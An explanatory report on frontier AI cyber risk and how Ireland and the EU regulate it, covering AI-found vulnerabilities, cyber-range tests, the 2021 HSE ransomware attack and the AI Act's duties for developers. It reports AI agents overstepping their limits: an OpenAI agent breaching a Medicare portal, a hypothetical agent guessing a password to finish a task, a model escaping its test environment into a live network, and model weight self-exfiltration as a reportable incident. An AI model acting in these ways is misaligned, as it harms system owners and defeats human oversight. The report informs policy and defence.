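# How Ireland and the European Union are responding to frontier AI cyber risk

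## What is frontier AI cyber risk, and who is responsible for it?

Frontier AI cyber risk is the danger that the most capable artificial intelligence models will make it faster, cheaper and easier to break into computer systems. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines frontier models as "the most advanced AI models available or under development", so a model may lose that status within months as better ones appear. Governments have particular reason to worry because hospitals, courts, tax offices and water companies run on software with undiscovered flaws, and AI models have become very good at finding them. The owners of those systems can use the same models to find and repair the flaws first. Much of the policy in Ireland and the European Union (EU) therefore concerns acting quickly, access to the models, and who has the authority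 to tell others to act.

### Vulnerability, exploit, patch

Suppose a hospital lets patients see their appointments on a website, and the address of each patient's page ends in a number. A patient who changes 1041 to 1042 sees a stranger's appointments, because the programmer forgot to make the site check that the page belongs to the person viewing it. That missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that someone could abuse. An exploit is a working way to abuse the flaw, such as a short script that tries every number and saves the appointments it finds. A patch is an update from the supplier that fixes the flaw, in this case by adding the check.

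The hospital is safe only once it has installed the patch, and the patch itself can reveal the flaw to attackers. Anyone can compare the old software with the new, find the added check and work out which attack it blocks. *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, an April 2026 analysis by CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's own institutions, describes attackers automating this comparison and turning flaws into working attacks within days. Sometimes attackers know about a flaw before the supplier has a patch, which makes it a zero-day. CERT-EU cites a Google estimate that exploitation now begins, on average, seven days before the patch comes out. In 2018 it began 63 days after disclosure.

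Intrusions usually take more than changing a number. An intruder may need one flaw to get in, another to gain an administrator's rights and a third to reach the database, and much of a hacker's skill is in combining them.

### What AI changes

Finding software flaws used to take scarce experts a long time. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities on its own, some in decades-old code. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave selected organisations access for defensive work. Other systems have had similar success. A system from the company AISLE found all twelve vulnerabilities fixed in the January 2026 release of OpenSSL, encryption software that specialists have examined for years.

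Models can also write exploits. CERT-EU reports a test in which Mythos Preview attacked known flaws in part of the Firefox browser and produced a working exploit 181 times in several hundred attempts. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two. The test covered one step of an attack on one component, so it does not show how easily the model would get through a ministry's defences. CERT-EU's analysts were more concerned that the newest models can chain several flaws together and reason about how an application is supposed to behave. This work used to require a specialist, and the exploit count does not measure it.

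AI also lets attackers work at a larger scale. An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and chooses its own steps towards a goal someone has given it. One operator can run many agents against many targets. An agent may fail most of the time and still find more openings than a human expert, because it can try thousands of approaches an hour. By lowering the cost of attacks, AI also makes them possible for less skilled attackers. CERT-EU gives the example of FunkSec, a criminal group of apparently modest technical ability that was briefly the world's most prolific user of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). According to the security firm Check Point, AI had generated much of the group's attack software.

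An attacker can also deceive a person instead of attacking software. In phishing, a false message persuades an employee to hand over a password or open a file. Many of these messages used to be easy to spot because of their clumsy grammar. A language model can write fluent English or Irish, adapt each message to what the recipient has posted online, and converse with hundreds of people at once. Related tools can imitate a manager's voice on the telephone. One defence is a login method that does not rely on the employee spotting the deception, such as a physical security key that does not work on a false site. CERT-EU lists phishing-resistant login among its basic recommendations.

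Public agencies have differed over whether frontier AI helps attackers or defenders more. Responding to Mythos Preview in April, Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that "the advantage is with cyber defenders", because software makers had the model and the centre saw no sign that attackers had anything comparable. CERT-EU, writing the same month, gave more weight to the progress of models that anyone can download, which were catching up with restricted models and whose safeguards users can remove. Defenders also have more work to do, because they must check every finding and test every repair, while an attacker needs only one working exploit. The NCSC's judgement could hold only while capabilities like those of Mythos Preview stayed in trusted hands.

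### Attackers using AI, and agents that act without orders

Criminal groups or states are behind most intrusions. A gang that has a model write its ransomware, or an intelligence service that directs a hundred AI agents against a foreign ministry, is using AI as a tool. People chose the target, and investigators can try to find them.

An agent can also break in without anyone telling it to. For example, a company might ask an agent to collect statistics from a public website. If the site refuses the request, the agent might guess a password so that it can finish the task, and the company may not notice for weeks. The headline of The Irish Times' *AI agents are hacking government agencies. It’s ‘really scary’ for cybersecurity* (2026), published in September, could have described either this kind of intrusion or one that someone ordered. Police can pursue a gang that orders an attack, but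 when nobody ordered it, it is more useful to ask the company that built the model and the company that ran it what they had tested, what limits they had set, and how soon they noticed.

Ireland's emergency planning fits human attackers better than stray AI agents. The NCSC's *National Cyber Emergency Plan* (2026) uses EU law's definition of an incident, which is any event that compromises data or the services that depend on it, so a break-in by a stray agent would count. But the plan's severity scale, which runs from a localised incident to a national emergency, describes every grade as a "cyber attack". The plan also lets the NCSC hand over the lead when the cause is "a non-malicious event such as systems failure or human error". Officials would have to decide during the incident whether an intrusion that no human intended counts as non-malicious.

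### Regulations, directives and national security

Whether an EU law is in force in Ireland today depends largely on its form. Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a regulation is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". The AI Act, which includes duties for the makers of the most capable models, is a regulation. So is the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to build digital products securely and supply patches. Neither needed an Irish statute to bind companies in Ireland.

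A directive requires each member state to achieve a result but lets the state choose how. The state must then pass its own law, a step called transposition. One example on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, is the working time directive, which sets rest periods and a weekly limit on hours but leaves each country to write the rules that apply them.

The main EU law on the security of essential services is the NIS2 Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). It sets security and incident-reporting duties for organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, health and public administration. Ireland has not finished transposing it into national law. Irish Legal News' *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published* reported on 2 December that the Cabinet had approved publication of the necessary bill. Irish regulators lack the national law they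 need to enforce the new duties until the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, passes that bill.

A state may still have to set up bodies to apply an EU regulation. In August, Anglo Celt's *Government announce Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026) covered a separate bill that would create an AI Office of Ireland, distinct from the EU AI Office inside the Commission. The Commission's Action Plan of July 2026 is a policy statement with no legal force over companies or states. One of its main promises is a guide for AI developers on giving European organisations access to restricted models. The Commission says the guide "will not introduce new obligations for providers".

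The EU has only the powers that its member states have given it in the treaties, and Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union provides that "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The EU can regulate the products that companies sell and the precautions that a power company takes, but it cannot direct Ireland's army or its intelligence work. Under Article 2 of NIS2, as reproduced on Springlex (2022), an unofficial copy of the directive, states also need not supply information if disclosing it would harm their essential interests in national security, public security or defence.

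The line is hard to draw in practice because one intrusion into a health network may be a breach of security rules, a crime and an act of espionage at once. Other countries may then receive the technical details of the attack but not what Ireland knows about who did it. Within Ireland, the NCSC's emergency plan also allows officials to handle such an incident "by other means" without calling the usual emergency group.

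### The EU bodies

The Commission, the EU's executive, is the only body that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, and it has been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Its EU AI Office handles supervision. In serious cases the Commission can fine a developer or have a model taken off the market. It can also take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to write a directive into national law, but none of these powers allow it to order an Irish hospital to disconnect a server.

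ENISA, the EU Agency for Cybersecurity, publishes guidance and runs shared services such as the European Union Vulnerability Database. The Action Plan gives it much of the new work, including a platform for testing AI in defensive tasks and a campaign to fix widely used open-source software. ENISA does not command national agencies, so results depend on what states and companies choose to do with its help.

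CERT-EU serves the EU's institutions, bodies, offices and agencies, which EU law calls Union entities. It has built a set of AI agents that use publicly available models to search applications for flaws, confirm them and draft patches. An Irish government department can read CERT-EU's published advice, but it would turn to the NCSC for help during an attack.

National officials agree on common approaches in the NIS Cooperation Group. Its members are representatives of the member states, the Commission and ENISA, according to *Chapter III*, a copy of part of NIS2 published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. *NIS 2 Chapter 3 Article 14*, Advisera's copy, lists the group's tasks, starting with guidance to national authorities on transposing the directive and on how researchers should report flaws to suppliers. This guidance can bring 27 national systems closer together, but it cannot force a country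 that is late in transposing the directive to act faster.

### The Irish bodies

The NCSC, founded in 2011, is an operational arm of the Department of Justice, Home Affairs and Migration. It warns government IT teams and the operators of critical infrastructure about threats, and it leads the response to major incidents across government. It also houses the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which receives reports and helps victims. The CSIRT's functions come from 2018 regulations (Oireachtas, 2021). The NCSC as a whole still has no statute of its own, but the December bill would give it one.

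Under the NCSC's plan, its staff "may request" that a department isolate its network or preserve its records during an emergency. The plan is guidance and is not binding. The organisation under attack runs its own response in the first instance, with support from the NCSC.

An Garda Síochána, the national police, investigates cybercrime, can seize digital assets and deals with foreign forces through Europol and Interpol. Its aims can conflict with those of the technicians, who want to wipe and rebuild a machine that the Gardaí want to keep as evidence. The Defence Forces protect military networks first, and may then lend staff and equipment to the NCSC under a 2015 policy of providing support "in so far as resources allow". The Gardaí and the Defence Forces have both long seconded people to the NCSC.

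The Government Chief Information Officer, an official in the department responsible for public expenditure, leads digital policy across the public service and provides shared IT to several departments. The office is important for prevention because its choices affect many systems at once. The emergency plan does not list the office as a member of the national coordination group.

Sector regulators would enforce NIS2. Matheson's *Cyberattacks are an imminent threat during Ireland’s EU Presidency*, a law firm's briefing, describes how the government's earlier draft divided the sectors. The Commission for Regulation of Utilities would oversee energy and water, the communications regulator ComReg would oversee digital infrastructure, and the Central Bank would oversee banking and financial markets. Four authorities would share transport, a body under the Minister for Health would cover health,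 and the NCSC would supervise everyone else. That would include public administration, which had no regulator of its own in the draft, so the NCSC would supervise the same departments it helps during an attack. The bill published in December provides for twelve sector authorities, more than the draft named, so some of these assignments may have changed.

| Body | Main job | Power over others |
|---|---|---|
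| European Commission and its EU AI Office | Supervise makers of general-purpose AI models | Binding orders and fines for those companies |
| ENISA | Guidance and shared EU services | Advice and support |
| CERT-EU | Protects the EU's own institutions | None over Irish bodies |
| NIS Cooperation Group | Common approach to NIS2 | Advice to national authorities |
| NCSC | Leads the response to major incidents | Requests and advice during an emergency |
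| Minister for Justice | Political oversight of the NCSC | Can activate the national emergency response |
| An Garda Síochána | Investigates cybercrime | Police powers under criminal law |
| Defence Forces | Protect military networks | Support for the NCSC on request |
| Government Chief Information Officer | Digital policy and shared IT | Policy and guidance for public bodies |
| Sector regulators | Oversee essential services | Existing sector powers; NIS2 powers await the bill |

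In a national emergency, most of the Irish bodies would meet as one group, chaired by the NCSC's director or another senior NCSC official. The chair seeks consensus and cannot override the statutory powers of another department or agency. If the members cannot agree on something urgent, the chair refers it to the ministers concerned and, if necessary, to the Taoiseach, Ireland's prime minister.

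## How exposed are Irish and European state systems?

State systems in Ireland and the rest of the EU are most exposed where ordinary security work is unfinished, because AI makes ordinary weaknesses easier to find and exploit. In tests, the strongest models can now take over a simulated network without human help, even one its designers tried to secure. Most recorded attacks on European governments have been much simpler, and the most damaging one in Ireland, against the health service in 2021, did not require AI.

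### What models can do in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures hacking ability partly by time horizon. Testers set a model many tasks, work out how long each would take a human expert, and find the task length at which the model succeeds a fixed share of the time, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability would succeed in four out of five attempts at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, though the model itself may take more or less time.

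In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, which means growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 a year, counting from late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering first appeared. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend by a wide margin. AISI cautions that its curve fits past results imperfectly and is not a forecast.

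Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, separately reached a similar answer. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus worked with ten professional security experts and found that these capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, against every 9.8 months over the whole period since 2019. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both now well out of date, succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours. That rate is still useful to an attacker, who can try again after failing. Both research teams capped how much text a model could process on each task, and an attacker with money can raise the cap.

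Tests of separate tasks leave out much of what an intruder does, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into and take over. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (the UK NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took it over in every run that finished, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

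AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer should not get the same help. The results better indicate what the models could do for someone who had bypassed the safeguards.

Safeguards offer little protection in open-weight models, which users can download. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. ENISA gave a longer estimate in a July paper summarised in CISO Community's *Cybersecurity in the frontier AI era* (2026), suggesting that open-weight models might reach a similar level to the frontier within nine to twelve months.

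The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reported that the model did about as well on three new ranges as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Still, the Irish NCSC's confidence in April rested on attackers having nothing comparable to Mythos Preview, and by the end of November they could download a model that performed about as well as a later Mythos model on those three ranges.

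### What attackers have done so far

Attackers hit public administration more than any other sector in the EU. ENISA (2026) found in its *Threat Landscape* report, published in September, that the sector accounted for 31.8% of incidents in 2025, compared with 8.5% for business services and 8% for transport. But 51.3% of all recorded activity consisted of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. Ideology drove 57.3% of the activity, money 29.3% and state espionage 5.9%. Denial of service also dominated the 586 publicly reported incidents in public administration that ENISA examined from 2024, according to CADE's *ENISA reports rising DDoS attacks against EU public administrations*.

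A count like this gives an afternoon's outage on a county council's website the same weight as the theft of a ministry's files. Kitson (2026), reporting on a later ENISA assessment in *European cyber security watchdog*, noted that the ideological attacks generally do little damage. ENISA considers ransomware the most harmful kind of incident in the short term.

The count probably also misses much espionage, since successful spies stay hidden. CERT-EU has a closer view of one set of government networks because it responds to intrusions at the EU's own institutions. It found that espionage and prepositioning (gaining access now for use later) were the main motive for the activity it tracked in 2025, at 38%. Seven of the nine significant incidents it responded to that year came through exploited vulnerabilities, including two zero-days. Frontier models excel at exploiting vulnerabilities, so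 those seven incidents are a better guide to future risk than a long list of website outages.

ENISA published a separate report on the state of cybersecurity in the Union on 10 November 2026. It rated the threat level as "substantial", which ENISA defines as a realistic possibility of serious disruption to essential services and EU institutions (EconoTimes, *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial*, 2026). Member states averaged 71.53 out of 100 on ENISA's index of cybersecurity maturity, capabilities and resources, and the agency placed most of them at a mature or advanced level. A country can score well for its strategy, staff and institutions and still have a hospital running an old, unpatched server.

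ENISA described attackers using AI to improve familiar methods, such as phishing, faked video and fraudulent websites, and to find vulnerabilities and write malicious software faster. The title of Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks and shrinking the time for exploitation* (2026) summarises the change. ENISA's detailed percentages cover 2025, and Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so the best European statistics on attacks cannot yet show what this year's models have changed.

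### The attack on the Health Service Executive

The Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health system, had more than 70,000 computers at about 4,000 locations in 2021. The consultancy PwC reconstructed that year's cyberattack in an independent review, which the HSE published in December 2021.

On 18 March an employee opened a spreadsheet attached to a phishing email, which let the intruders into one workstation. On 31 March the antivirus software on that machine detected two tools that ransomware gangs often use, but it was set only to monitor, not to block them. The intruders reached the HSE's servers on 7 May and spread into several hospitals over the next few days. Some of the hospitals noticed suspicious activity. On 13 May the HSE's security supplier emailed about unhandled alerts on at least 16 systems. In the early hours of 14 May, eight weeks after the employee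 opened the spreadsheet, the criminal gang Conti set off the encryption.

The HSE shut down all its IT systems to stop the ransomware spreading. Hospital staff went back to pen and paper, and patients across the country had appointments cancelled. The government refused to pay a ransom, but Conti released a decryption key on 20 May. The HSE still needed until September to decrypt all its servers. It estimated the direct cost at about €100 million. In 2022 the Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits the state's accounts, reported that the HSE expected to need another €657 million over seven years for the improvements the review recommended.

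PwC found that the gang had used well-known techniques and software, and blamed the extent of the damage on weaknesses at the HSE. No senior person was responsible for cybersecurity. The network had few internal barriers, so an intruder in one part could reach the rest. Around 30,000 machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft had stopped supporting. The HSE also had no effective way of monitoring its systems and acting on alerts. PwC thought the outcome could have been worse, for instance if the gang had set out to destroy data.

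No model available in 2021 could have carried out this attack. A gang attempting it today could use AI agents that work around the clock, and might need much less than eight weeks. The HSE received several warnings in those weeks, and a well-run security team could have acted on any of them. If the same warnings had arrived over a single weekend, even a good team might have missed them. The shorter timescale is only an inference from the tests on simulated networks, and Conti may have had its own reasons for waiting.

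### Break-ins that did involve AI

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

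So at least two months passed before the government knew, longer than Conti spent inside the HSE's network. The HSE learned of its intruders on the morning of 14 May because a ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid. An agent that strays into a system while doing another task makes no ransom demand, so the owner has to spot the intrusion in its own records or hear about it from the developer. Irish departments and agencies run many portals that give people and organisations access to official data, and they could be just as slow to discover an intrusion.

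*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American consultancy Booz Allen, describes three more cases. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which AI had done almost all the work. In July 2026, a model discovered new vulnerabilities, escaped from its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network, in what Booz Allen calls the Hugging Face incident. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about how they contain and test their models. The third case is closest to what worries European governments, but it has the weakest evidence. By mid-August, suspected Chinese operators had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen repeats this report without evidence of its own, and it has a commercial interest in raising alarm because it sells cyber services to governments.

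### Ireland's risk assessment and the supermarket fridges

The NCSC's *2025 National Cyber Risk Assessment* (2025) gives Ireland's official view of systemic risk, meaning an event at one organisation that spreads to others and harms public health, safety, the economy or national security. Officials listed the functions the country depends on, identified the organisations that perform them and rated how critical each one is. They then looked at how trouble could spread. The threat levels are expert judgements reviewed by people in each sector, not calculated probabilities. The NCSC grouped the risks under geopolitics, changing technology and supply chains.

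The NCSC judged that a successful attack aimed directly at Ireland's critical infrastructure was relatively unlikely, and named cybercrime as the main threat to citizens, businesses and infrastructure. It was also concerned about espionage, because it regularly sees groups aligned with foreign states scanning government and state-owned networks for weaknesses, and expects more of this. Some of these groups pass off their attacks as the work of activists, as the NCSC observed during the recent European elections in Ireland.

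An attacker can also harm Ireland without targeting it. The NCSC pointed to infrastructure that Ireland shares with its neighbours, such as undersea cables and gas interconnectors. It also warned that an attack on a product or service elsewhere could disrupt Irish users.

Within months the NCSC's director, Richard Browne, considered parts of the assessment out of date. In February 2026 he told RTÉ's *Behind the Story* that officials had written it in October and November, that the centre had since seen "a dramatic rise in AI-enabled attacks", and that "it's already worse than we thought". He also said that the NCSC sees espionage very regularly, particularly in government, although Ireland has never formally blamed another country for a cyber incident. Few people know as much as Browne about attacks on Irish networks, so his remark is good evidence that AI-enabled attacks increased. It is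 weak evidence of the size of the increase, because he gave no figures and was looking forward in the same interview to a new law and more staff for his organisation.

In November 2026 an attack reached Ireland through a product used across Europe. Supermarkets in at least nine countries found that someone had tampered with their fridges and freezers, according to *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe* (Coker, 2026). Some units had reportedly received instructions to warm to 50°C. In Ireland the suspected attack affected 13 SuperValu shops. The chain's owner, Musgrave, linked the trouble to one brand of refrigeration equipment and took chilled and frozen products off sale in those shops. *SuperValu stores affected by suspected cyberattack* (Connaught Telegraph, 2026) reported that a large amount of fresh food went to waste.

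Gardaí and the NCSC were examining the attacks for possible links to ransomware or hostile states, according to *SuperValu cyberattack* (O'Keeffe, 2026). Christophe Hansen, the EU's commissioner for agriculture and food, called the attacks a deliberate attempt to disrupt the food supply. Nobody had claimed responsibility or confirmed how the attackers got in. The only person who mentions AI in Coker's account of the fridge attacks is an executive at Claroty, a security company, who said in general terms that it helps attackers scan networks for weaknesses. The attackers may have used AI, but there is no public evidence that they did.

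Similar attacks had hit French supermarkets in October, through equipment from the suppliers Danfoss and Copeland. Infosecurity Magazine reported in mid-October that the number of Danfoss controllers exposed to the internet in France had since fallen by 71%. Apparently many owners could reduce the danger within days once they had a reason to.

The Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, responded to the SuperValu incident by describing cyberattacks as "almost daily" and "very, very worrying", in The Irish Times' *‘Almost daily’ cyberattacks are ‘very, very worrying’, warns Taoiseach* (2026). If Ireland resembles the rest of the EU, many of those daily attacks are attempts to knock a website offline. The evidence that AI played a part in the more serious incidents varies a great deal:

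| Incident | Evidence of AI involvement |
|---|---|
| HSE ransomware, 2021 | None |
| Espionage campaign, reported in autumn 2025 | Anthropic reported that AI did almost all the work |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | An OpenAI agent was the intruder |
| Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | A model broke out of a test environment |
| Government bodies in an Asian country, August 2026 | Second-hand reports |
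| Espionage against the Irish government | Browne did not say whether AI played a part |
| SuperValu fridges, November 2026 | None made public |

### Faster and cheaper, but not novel

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that they expected frontier AI to transform both cyber attack and defence. They wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*. In early November the UK NCSC said it strongly expected AI-powered malicious software to feature in ransomware attacks on British critical infrastructure by 2028. Outsiders cannot easily check these forecasts, because the agencies draw partly on intelligence they do not publish.

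CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) covered a UK NCSC report of 24 November. Since September, the agency had observed "a marked rise" in attacks by people who combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. The agency believed good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

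This is the strongest evidence against alarm, and it is more convincing because the same agency had signed the June warning. But it reassures only organisations that follow good practice, and the UK NCSC thinks too few do. When it published its annual review in November, it complained in *Cyber chief* (2026) that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations open to AI that uncovers longstanding weaknesses. The HSE was an organisation of this kind in 2021, and the Conti attack on it required no novel techniques.

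Cheaper attacks can also do more harm without becoming more sophisticated, because attackers can make more attempts. Suppose each attempt against a public body has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, independent of the others. The chance of at least one break-in after *n* attempts is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is about 10% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, because many rely on the same flaw, so fixing it stops all of those attempts. For the same reason, good security practice works well against attackers who mostly repeat known methods. A body that leaves the flaw open remains exposed, because automated agents will keep trying it.

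The Five Eyes agencies gave advice that would have been familiar ten years ago. They told organisations to connect fewer systems to the outside, install patches sooner, deal with unsupported systems, restrict who can reach critical systems, and rehearse for a breach. Much of this was missing at the HSE. The agencies also urged defenders to use AI to find vulnerabilities earlier and respond to incidents faster.

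The UK NCSC's finding may not hold for long. It is based on attacks that the agency knew about, by people using cheap models or resold access, and the most skilled intruders are the least likely to appear in such a sample. Kimi K3.1 Pro became available for download only in November, so most of the attacks since September came too early to show what criminals can do with it. Models are also finding new flaws, including those that forced emergency repairs to the web language PHP in October. A hospital cannot patch a flaw before a fix exists, but it can limit how far an intruder gets by dividing its network so that one infected workstation does not lead to every server, and by having someone on duty who reads the alerts.

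## What can the EU AI Act make AI developers do?

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission some influence over how well new AI models can hack, which a hospital defending its own network can't control. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, guard the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with inspections and fines and, as a last resort, by having a model taken off the EU market. Lawyers disagree about whether the duties apply when a model breaks out of its developer's own tests, as models from OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer.

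### Which models the duties cover

The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever it is based, according to *Article 2 Scope*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision. OpenAI in San Francisco therefore has the same duties as Mistral in Paris for a model it offers in the EU. A general-purpose model can perform many tasks competently, and other companies can build it into their products. All developers of such models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. The security duties apply only to a narrower category, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk.

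The Commission publishes an up-to-date text of the Act, one article to a page. Under Article 51, a model belongs in the narrower category if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators can establish with benchmarks and other technical tools. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single piece of computer arithmetic, such as one multiplication. For a language model, engineers usually estimate the total with a simple formula:

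training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words in its training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to correct it. An illustrative model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens gives:

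6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25

That is 2.4 times the threshold. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which may happen while the model is still in training. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the duties apply until the Commission agrees.

Training effort is only a rough guide to how well a model can hack. Many recent models use a mixture of experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion per token and trains on the same 20 trillion tokens comes to 4.8 × 10^24 operations, less than half the threshold, but it might still be good at finding vulnerabilities. The Commission can place such a model in the category on its own initiative or after an alert from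 the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. It must also revise the threshold when technology makes that necessary. But a decision about a single model takes time, and officials first have to notice that the model is dangerous.

### Four duties

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a non-profit organisation's copy of the provision, sets out what developers of these models must do:

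- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that come from developing the model as well as from selling or using it;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the EU AI Office "without undue delay", with possible remedies;
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on against cyberattack.

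The last duty matters because anyone who stole a restricted model's weights could run it without its safeguards, as anyone can with an open-weight model.

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that arises from the abilities of the most capable models and could do harm across the EU, for instance to public health or public security. When enforcement began, the Commission included cyber offence and loss of control among its examples in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The duties therefore cover both criminals who misuse a model and models that act outside human control.

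The reporting duty covers only serious incidents, which the Act defines by their consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An incident in which an agent entered a government portal and took little or nothing might not meet that definition. Developers report to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. Article 55 does not require them to tell the owner of the affected system, so a delay like the one after the Medicare breach could also happen in Ireland, unless data protection law or the developer's own policy led to an earlier warning.

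### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or when a risk is too high. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary. Developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with Article 55, while others must show the Commission that they comply in another way.

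The Code's safety and security chapter requires every signatory to examine cyber offence, the risk that a model makes attacks much easier or more damaging, for example by automating the search for vulnerabilities and the writing of exploits. A company should write down in advance what level of ability it would consider unacceptable without extra protection. If its new model begins to produce working exploits during training, the company has to measure what the model can do, compare the result with that level and decide whether to continue.

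Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, points out that signatories must do this over the model's whole lifecycle, including before release. They may continue to develop, release or use the model only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour.

The company would normally also need independent outside evaluators. The Code makes exceptions for a model at least as safe as one already assessed, and for a developer that searches properly but cannot find anyone qualified. Evaluators are hard to find within the EU because most of the leading ones are elsewhere, as the European Commission acknowledged in its Action Plan. The Commission plans to support European evaluation capacity from 2027.

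The Code lists "staging the access to the model" as an example of a safeguard developers can use if the risk is too high. Anthropic did something similar in April when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. But the Code doesn't require staged access, so a developer may release a model to everyone at once if it can show that other safeguards are adequate.

The developer puts the results in a model report and sends it to the AI Office with any reports from outside evaluators. According to Pistillo, the model report must describe how the developer has used the model, including to develop or oversee other models, and outline its plans for developing the model over the next six months. The AI Office can thus learn about some uses that the public never sees.

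The Code also sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". In the 2025 text, a signatory has two days to make an initial report on a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of the company. It has ten days if someone has died and 15 for other serious harm. These periods begin when the company becomes aware of the incident and its model's part in it, so a developer that monitors its agents badly may report an incident months after it happened and still meet the deadline.

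The Commission's list of signatories to the Code, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. None of the large Chinese developers was on the list. Meta and the Chinese developers still have the duties in Article 55 if they put a qualifying model on the EU market, but the AI Office has to work out with each of them what counts as compliance.

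The Code's main weakness is that each signatory decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. A company under commercial pressure has an incentive to set a high limit, or to conclude that its model is just below it. The AI Office can challenge that judgement, but it needs enough information and expertise to do so.

### From a request for documents to a recall

The developers' duties began a year before the Commission could enforce them. During that year, according to Tech Policy Press, the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said that requests for information and access to models would become mandatory in August, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news agency Agence Europe. The Commission now has a series of increasingly intrusive powers.

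Under Article 91, the Commission can begin by demanding the documents that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The demand must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. The Scientific Panel can ask the Commission to send one.

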